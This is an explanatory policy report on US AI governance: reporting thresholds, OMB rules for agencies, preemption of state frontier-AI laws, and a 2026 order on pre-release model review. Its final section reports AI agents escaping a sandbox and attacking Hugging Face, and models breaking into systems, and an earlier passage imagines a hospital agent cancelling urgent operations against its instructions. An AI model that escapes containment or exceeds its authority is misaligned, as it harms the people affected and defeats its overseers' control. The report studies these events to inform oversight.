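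Compute has several faults as a measure of danger. Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models every year. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply by connecting it to new tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Compute doesn't indicate how people will use a model, and the Arkansas home-care algorithm caused harm with a tiny fraction of this computing power.

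The order set the main threshold at 10^26 operations and a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also directed the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. The main threshold was aimed at future models. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold.

Compute is a reasonably good way to decide which developers should answer questions, but it would be a poor way to decide which models are safe, and the order did not use it for that. Bills now before Congress set their own tests.

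### Did the order go beyond the statute?

Republican members of Congress and technology trade groups argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act too far. They said Congress wrote the Act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, whereas AI developers were selling chatbots to the public and there was no shortage for the government to fix. The Act lets officials gather the information they need to carry it out, but critics thought the order looked like the start of a system for supervising AI.

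Commerce's explanation of the proposed rule gave critics some support. The rule would have amended the department's regulations on surveys of the defence industry, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also said the information was vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". That purpose sounds more like product regulation than an inventory of suppliers. Critics could also cite the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in West Virginia v. EPA, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Congress had debated AI for years without giving anyone a general power to oversee it.

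Defenders reasonably replied that the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that advanced models matter to both the armed forces and their enemies. Compulsory surveys under the Act were routine, and the order required only information, which is much less intrusive than a licence or a ban.

The defence is strongest for facts about computing capacity and the security of model weights, because earlier surveys covered similar subjects. It is weaker for a permanent duty to describe safety measures on commercial products. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the matter, so a future president who tried the same approach would face the same legal uncertainty.

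### The repeal

Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the repealed order and to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the aim of American "dominance" in AI.

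The repeal of the 2023 executive order ended the reporting duty on developers, along with the instructions to seek reports from cloud companies and to make safety guidelines for critical infrastructure compulsory. NIST's risk framework survived because it rests on a statute. The AI Safety Institute also continued, although it had no statutory basis.

A final reporting rule would have been harder to remove, since withdrawing it would normally have taken months. But Trump's order directed agencies to grant all available exemptions from such rules until the rules could be withdrawn, so a final rule might have remained in effect for a while without producing many reports.

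### New rules for agencies' own AI

The other part of Biden's programme covered the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It ordered agencies to put safeguards on AI that affected people's safety or rights by 1 December 2024, or stop using it. Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum within 60 days. On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

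The new memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including controlling traffic, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and allocating care under public insurance. The memorandum would therefore cover a federal agency that used software like Arkansas's, but it does not bind states.

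Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for such AI. Suppose a veterans' hospital wants software that looks for signs of cancer in colonoscopy images.

1. It tests the software before use, under conditions close to those in its own clinics. If the vendor will not share the code, the hospital can run its own images through the system and check the answers.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
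3. It monitors the results for new faults, such as a drop in accuracy after the clinic buys different cameras.
4. It trains doctors to interpret the output.
5. It provides human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives patients a timely human review and a way to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It asks doctors and patients for feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

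Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. This exemption could matter a great deal, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet been deployed. The memorandum also does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

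M-25-21 kept much of the earlier memorandum but weakened several protections:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026, with no procedure for extensions |
| Who can decide that a listed use is not covered | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
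| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for AI affecting rights | Not a minimum practice |
| Letting people opt out | Expected for AI affecting rights | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Testing for unequal accuracy between demographic groups | Required for AI affecting rights | No separate test; the impact assessment covers unlawful discrimination |

The loss of notice makes appeals less useful, because a person who loses a benefit through a software error may never suspect the software and so may not know what to challenge.

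### Why these rules survived

Congress had already required some of this work. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and agencies must publish plans for complying with that guidance every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses each year. Trump could change the guidance, but he could not lawfully leave agencies without any. He could end developers' reporting duty on his own because no statute specifically required it.

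There were also political reasons for this continuity. Trump had begun the inventories himself with an order in 2020, and rules for agencies put little burden on AI developers. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, saw the continuity as a sign of bipartisan support for such safeguards.

The statutes do more to ensure that guidance exists than to keep it strong. OMB removed the duty to notify people without asking Congress, and a later director could cut the minimum practices further. A president who wants a safeguard to last therefore needs Congress to write its substance into law. That was hardly possible for developer reporting in 2023. An order that might last only one term was still a way to learn what developers should have to report, although developers could wait for the election.

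### How well agencies comply

The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings put it at 69%, because they started from different 2024 totals. GovExec used 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133, which produces Brookings's rate. Some of the growth reflects clearer instructions on what to report.

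Agencies classed 445 of these uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Brookings published this figure in mid-April 2026, when some agencies had only just updated their inventories, so the share may have fallen since.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from operation. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Departments of Transportation,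 Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations, so the missing records concern some of the most consequential AI in government.

An agency can also comply by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, which seems reasonable for general office software. It is harder to accept for some of the 32 uses that Brookings found agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. But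 if the FBI software puts a serious threat at the bottom of the list, an agent may never read it and so never correct the mistake.

This test was less of a change than Brookings suggests, since agencies already had to ask under M-24-10 whether AI was "a principal basis" for a decision. Of the uses flagged in 2024 that Brookings could match to 2025, 85% were still high-impact, and eight other matched uses became high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial copy of OMB's data, counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled were not. Formal waivers are rarer. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

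In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on five high-impact AI systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated M-25-21, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Four of the five had no records of data testing. IRS staff said they had checked the data, as FedScoop reported in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. They may well have done so, but without records nobody can tell whether the checks would have caught an error that singled out the wrong taxpayers. The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026. Its research division said in July that it was still waiting for Treasury guidance on how to apply the memorandum.

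The public inventories leave out many AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65 of the 126 AI uses active at the IRS in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. The Defense Department, which does not have to list its individual uses, told auditors it had 378 as of February 2026. In October, another GAO report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, on the department's "Responsible AI" programme, found problems with staffing and cooperation between the department's offices.

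Agencies can fail to comply even with a clear statute. The Small Business Administration had used AI since at least 2021, when it adopted a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop, GAO found that the agency did not publish an inventory of its AI uses until spring 2026, more than three years after Congress required agencies to publish one every year. M-25-21 does not give the public a right to enforce its terms, so people affected by an agency's AI must rely on OMB, inspectors and Congress to press for compliance, or sue under some other law.

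## The dispute over state AI laws, from 2025

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no federal rule required developers to report their safety tests. California, New York and Illinois have since passed safety laws for frontier models. AI companies want Congress to replace such laws with one set of national rules. Many safety advocates would accept this only if the national rules were at least as strong as the state laws.

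Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal "ceiling" stops states from going further than Congress has, while a federal "floor" displaces only weaker state laws. Preemption is the main reason for companies to support a federal safety bill, so sponsors can offer it in exchange for audits and reporting duties. Sponsors lose the support of the industry and its allies if they offer too little preemption, and of safety advocates and most Democrats if they offer too much. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party holds, so a sponsor can seldom ignore either side.

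### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans made the first attempt at preemption in 2025, when they added a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill without offering safety rules in return. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to put preemption into the defence bill for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

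Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium oppose preemption. Senator Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. By September 2026 he was negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. That money is what remains after a state has paid to build its networks.

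The order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. A conflict is hard to show because Congress has passed no AI safety statute. The government could argue instead that a state is unconstitutionally regulating commerce in other states, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023 when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

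The White House also pressed state lawmakers directly. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill to require safety plans and incident reports from developers of frontier models. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Despite the federal pressure, New York's Democratic governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Connecticut's signed a broad AI law the following spring over the industry's objections.

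In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for two things it could not achieve by executive order: a "minimally burdensome national standard" and the preemption of state laws on developers' liability. The framework also opposed creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), so it offered safety advocates very little in exchange for the state laws.

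### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require an outside audit.

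New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. New York does not require an outside audit either.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. Like the California and New York laws, it covers developers of the largest models and critical safety incidents, but it adds an annual independent audit of whether a company follows its published safety plan. In California and New York, officials and the public depend much more on the company's own account.

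### The three-year freeze in the June draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety duties for large developers with a ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and could enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

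Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would override the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override the California and Illinois laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could override all three. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, since Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three laws. Her office also said the ban would reach a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content.

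The preemption clause drew more attention than the safety duties. Industry groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, but the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. Fiefia was among them, so the opposition was not only Democratic. The lawmakers feared that technology companies would use the clause in court to challenge state laws it was not meant to cover.

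In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. He wanted Congress to fix the bill and pass it.

### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) seven weeks later. Its preemption clause would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for users of AI, protections for minors and control over what state governments buy. California's law on training data would probably also survive, because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

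The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date, so states would regain their powers in these areas only if Congress changed the law.

The clause might also leave some developers with no duty to report incidents. The bill's incident rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the clause bars states from requiring reports of incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. If a smaller model failed dangerously, the federal government would not require a report, and a state might be unable to. The sponsors could close this gap by limiting the clause to the models their bill covers.

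Narrowing the clause gained some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June preemption, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office published by Capitol Releases. Her office published praise from nine organisations, but none from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that wants a single national standard.

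On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would make the clause a floor. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one and would lose only weaker ones. She had not published the bill's text by the end of the month. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is also drafting a bill with a floor and would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

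Two other drafts include preemption. The one Cruz is negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was still unpublished in mid-September. Anthropic has privately circulated a bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers the same three subjects.

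### What would happen to the Illinois audit

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027 exactly as introduced, Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audit requirement that day, because the preemption clause has no delayed start. The bill also requires an annual audit, but large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire an auditor. For up to a year, no state or federal law would require an audit of a developer's safety plan.

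Illinois could fight this in court by arguing that its audit requirement is not "new", since it would be older than the federal Act. A developer would answer that the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. It could also cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), where the sponsors explain that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The developer would probably win, but Congress could settle the matter in advance by deleting "new" or naming the laws it means to displace.

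Trahan's floor would probably save the Illinois audit during the first year, since a state audit protects people more than no audit. Once the federal audit began, the outcome would depend on how the bill compared the two. If both were annual and equally thorough, the Illinois audit would be neither stronger nor weaker, a case the outline does not cover. Under Trahan's floor, Illinois could improve its chances by requiring an audit every six months, an option it would not have under the bill as introduced.

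| Version | State laws displaced | Duration | Annual audit in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically on how developers build models | Three years, unless renewed | Probably suspended |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | "New" duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | Probably displaced at once |
| Trahan's November outline | Laws weaker than the federal one | Not yet known | Survives if stronger than the federal audit; unclear if equal |

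The gap of up to a year is easy to remove without a floor. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Companies would still get a single standard, but later.

### One rulebook or fifty

Companies have a good argument against state rules on how AI is trained, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If Illinois made a developer change how it trains that model, customers in Texas would get the changed version too, although Texans had no vote on the rule. The strictest large state could in effect set national policy. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according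 to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But when it published that count in November 2025, only one of the three frontier laws, California's, had been signed. The three laws overlap and don't obviously contradict each other, so the extra work of complying with all of them is mostly repeated paperwork. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours for New York also meets California's 15-day deadline, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no rule elsewhere.

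The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave most state AI laws in place, because most of them have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is for preempting state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging this bill. About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI.

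The case for uniform rules would be stronger if states began to make incompatible demands, for instance if each required its own approval before a model's release. That could happen, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026 and many candidates had promised action on technology.

Defenders of state laws point to Congress's failure to act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" and said that restricting them would be a "generational mistake." The states' record on frontier safety supports him, since three states passed laws in less than a year while Congress passed none. If Congress replaced those laws with federal rules that a later administration neglected, no state could step in. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk somewhat by letting state attorneys general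 sue to enforce its duties, but they could not strengthen the federal rules.

State laws have also given Congress provisions to copy. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe much as California does, sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York, and includes an annual audit like the one in Illinois. California's law has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not yet taken effect, so nobody knows whether a shorter deadline or an outside auditor prevents accidents. A federal law enacted now that barred stricter state rules would end the comparison before it produced results, while one that set only a minimum would let states keep trying stricter rules.

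## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

On 2 June 2026, while Congress was still arguing about state laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give security agencies early access to their most capable models for review. The order binds federal agencies, but developers can choose whether to take part. The move was unexpected because the administration had ended Biden's reporting requirement on its first day.

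### Claude Mythos Preview and the shelved draft

The administration changed course because of one model's skill at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first gave only about 50 organisations access to the model. A criminal or a hostile government with a similar model could have used unfixed flaws to attack banks and hospitals.

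Officials disagreed about how to respond. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May some wanted the government to see new models first, without any power to block their release. One early draft of an order would have made review compulsory. Later that month the White House cyber office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a voluntary version that Trump was expected to sign within days, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Trump then abandoned a draft that would have given the government up to 90 days of access.

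The order he signed in June gives testers up to 30 days, one-third of the time in earlier drafts if the reports about those drafts are right. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change from the drafts and a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied at a Senate hearing that the White House had scaled the order back.

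### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to set up the review, in consultation with NIST and others.

**A classified benchmark.** The agencies must develop a secret process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, and it avoids giving attackers a list of useful techniques. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures the right things.

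The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Biden's order used training compute to decide which developers had to report. Measuring ability directly is better because it can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but developers cannot tell in advance whether their models will be covered.

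A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model later than those partners, though many press reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer five days. The government must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against theft by its own staff.

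**Joint choice of partners.** Developers may work with the government to choose which organisations get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this role against companies it was in conflict with. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and so barred defence contractors from using its technology.

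**No authority for licensing.** Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This stops officials from citing the review provisions as authority for a licence, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. Just Security explains that the order could not have created a licence by itself, because it invokes no statute that would support one.

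### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron and hopes to release it in spring 2027. Its engineers have used an early version to write code since November 2026. If the developer cooperates at every step, the calendar might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Limits in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether Heron qualifies, while training continues | The developer does not have to ask |
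| 1 February | The NSA director designates Heron after it exceeds the secret threshold | No deadline for the decision |
| 8 February | Government testers get access | At most 30 days |
| 10 March | Twenty banks, utilities and hospitals get access | No criteria for partners and no minimum period |
| 7 April | The developer releases Heron to the public | The developer sets the date |

The review delays Heron by 30 days if the developer would otherwise have given it to partners on 8 February, but causes no delay if the developer had planned to wait until March. If Heron fell below the threshold, the developer could release it at once.

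Suppose that on 20 February the testers find that Heron can break into records software used by hundreds of hospitals. They can warn the software's maker, which would have about six weeks to distribute a fix before the public release. They can also ask the developer to delay the release, but the order does not let them require it, even if the hospitals are still exposed on 7 April. An official who wanted to stop the release would have to use another law.

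### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, working with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that choose to join. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

AI tools can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste effort searching for the same one. Gold Eagle's staff collect reports of flaws, check that they are real and decide which are most urgent. Engineers from government and industry then work on fixes. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives the reports, and the searches will use closed models such as Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for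 cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, administrators were still building a way to share the flaws without leaking them to attackers.

This may be the order's most useful contribution to preventing accidents. A patch closes a security hole to both criminals and AI agents that have strayed from their tasks, so nobody has to predict how an agent will behave. But it protects only those who install it, which can be difficult for a small hospital with few technical staff. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, though Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. Federal civilian agencies must patch according to risk under a binding directive that CISA issued in June, ExecutiveGov reported in *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

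Gold Eagle also depends on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026, and a senior official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if it lapsed. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew the law for ten years through the annual defence bill, according to Riley in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*.

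### The secret framework of August 2026

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Google also attended. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

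Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the August meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with restricted access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Many developers of less advanced systems would probably fall outside the process.

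The framework excludes open-weight models, though officials told companies that they might add them later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. This exclusion is a serious weakness. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one, so testing before release is more valuable for open models. American restrictions would not stop people from downloading Chinese models, but a review could still give defenders time to prepare for the release of an American open model.

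OpenAI's Astra is the clearest confirmed case of a review since August. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, saying of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it," in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A review is not the same as formal designation by the NSA, and no results from this one are public.

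The administration's defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Security is a good reason to classify the benchmark, as the order requires, but a weaker reason to hide the procedure, since knowing how long a review lasts or how to apply for one would not help an attacker. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," said Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank. People in the industry told Semafor that companies not invited to the briefing may stay out of the program because they know too little about the process. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a public records request for the document.

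### How voluntary is the review?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to take them offline. The administration relaxed the controls some weeks later. On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although Altman called it "bad news". The company released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

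The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps made the programme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The critics argue persuasively that a developer that has just seen the government force a rival's products off the market has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review. Their argument is weaker when they treat the two summer cases as examples of the framework in operation, because the framework did not yet exist. Some companies would probably cooperate even without a threat, as OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed government testing since 2024.

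Informal pressure may produce more testing than a purely voluntary scheme, but it is a poor substitute for a law. A company cannot easily challenge a request in court, and officials could treat one developer more harshly than another without having to explain why. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to authorise such action and require public disclosure and judicial review.

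### The case for the order

The order's defenders can first argue that it produced results quickly. The agencies finished the framework in two months, whereas Biden's Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule after almost 15 months. Because models improve every few months, a modest framework already in place may be more useful than a stronger one still awaiting public comments.

Bringing in the NSA also gives testers knowledge that few companies have. NSA staff know how foreign governments break into networks and can compare a model's methods with techniques that are still secret. CAISI can also work with classified information, but its budget is small.

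The process should not affect ordinary products. A company that sells invoice-sorting software has no reason to submit it, and for the developer of a covered model, the process is limited to 30 days. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include major AI developers, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 was short, but one case is weak evidence of how long later reviews will take.

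Some supporters see the order as a start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark could become the basis for compulsory review. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI asked for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article also noted that such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies.

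### Accidents outside the review

The review selects models by their ability to hack, but many accidents do not require that ability. For example, an agent that books operations for a hospital might keep cancelling urgent ones, despite instructions not to, to make the timetable more efficient. Its mistakes could kill patients, but it would score badly on a hacking benchmark and so would not be a covered frontier model.

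Like the Kimi K3 evaluation, the benchmark measures what a model can do when told to attack, not whether it would attack unprompted. Government testers could use their 30 days to look for unprompted attacks, since the order does not restrict them to cyber tests. But the order does not require this, and the public cannot find out whether they do it.

The timing leaves another gap, because the developer's engineers have already been using Heron for three months when officials get access on 8 February. If Heron had escaped from a test environment in December, it could have done the damage before the NSA designated it. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a developer's own tests. After that summer's failures, a director at LawAI, a legal research group, called for greater visibility into how companies use AI internally. The August advice to submit nearly finished models works against this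 by encouraging developers to come forward later.

The agencies could ask developers, without a new order, to tell them about a model before employees begin using it widely, since developers may already consult them about models under development. A developer could still refuse, and requiring notice would probably take an act of Congress.

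## The incidents of 2026 and who answers for them

The June order gives officials no right to see a model while its developer is still training or testing it, and the best-known AI accidents of 2026 happened at that stage. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. By October, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models, and OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about what its agents had done. No federal statute assigns liability when an AI agent causes harm, so victims and prosecutors have to use older laws written mainly with people in mind.

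### What happened

OpenAI was running its agents in a "sandbox", a closed environment with limited access to the internet. The agents escaped and used exposed logins to reach at least four public services, according to an article from Ted Lieu's office. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face fought off the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

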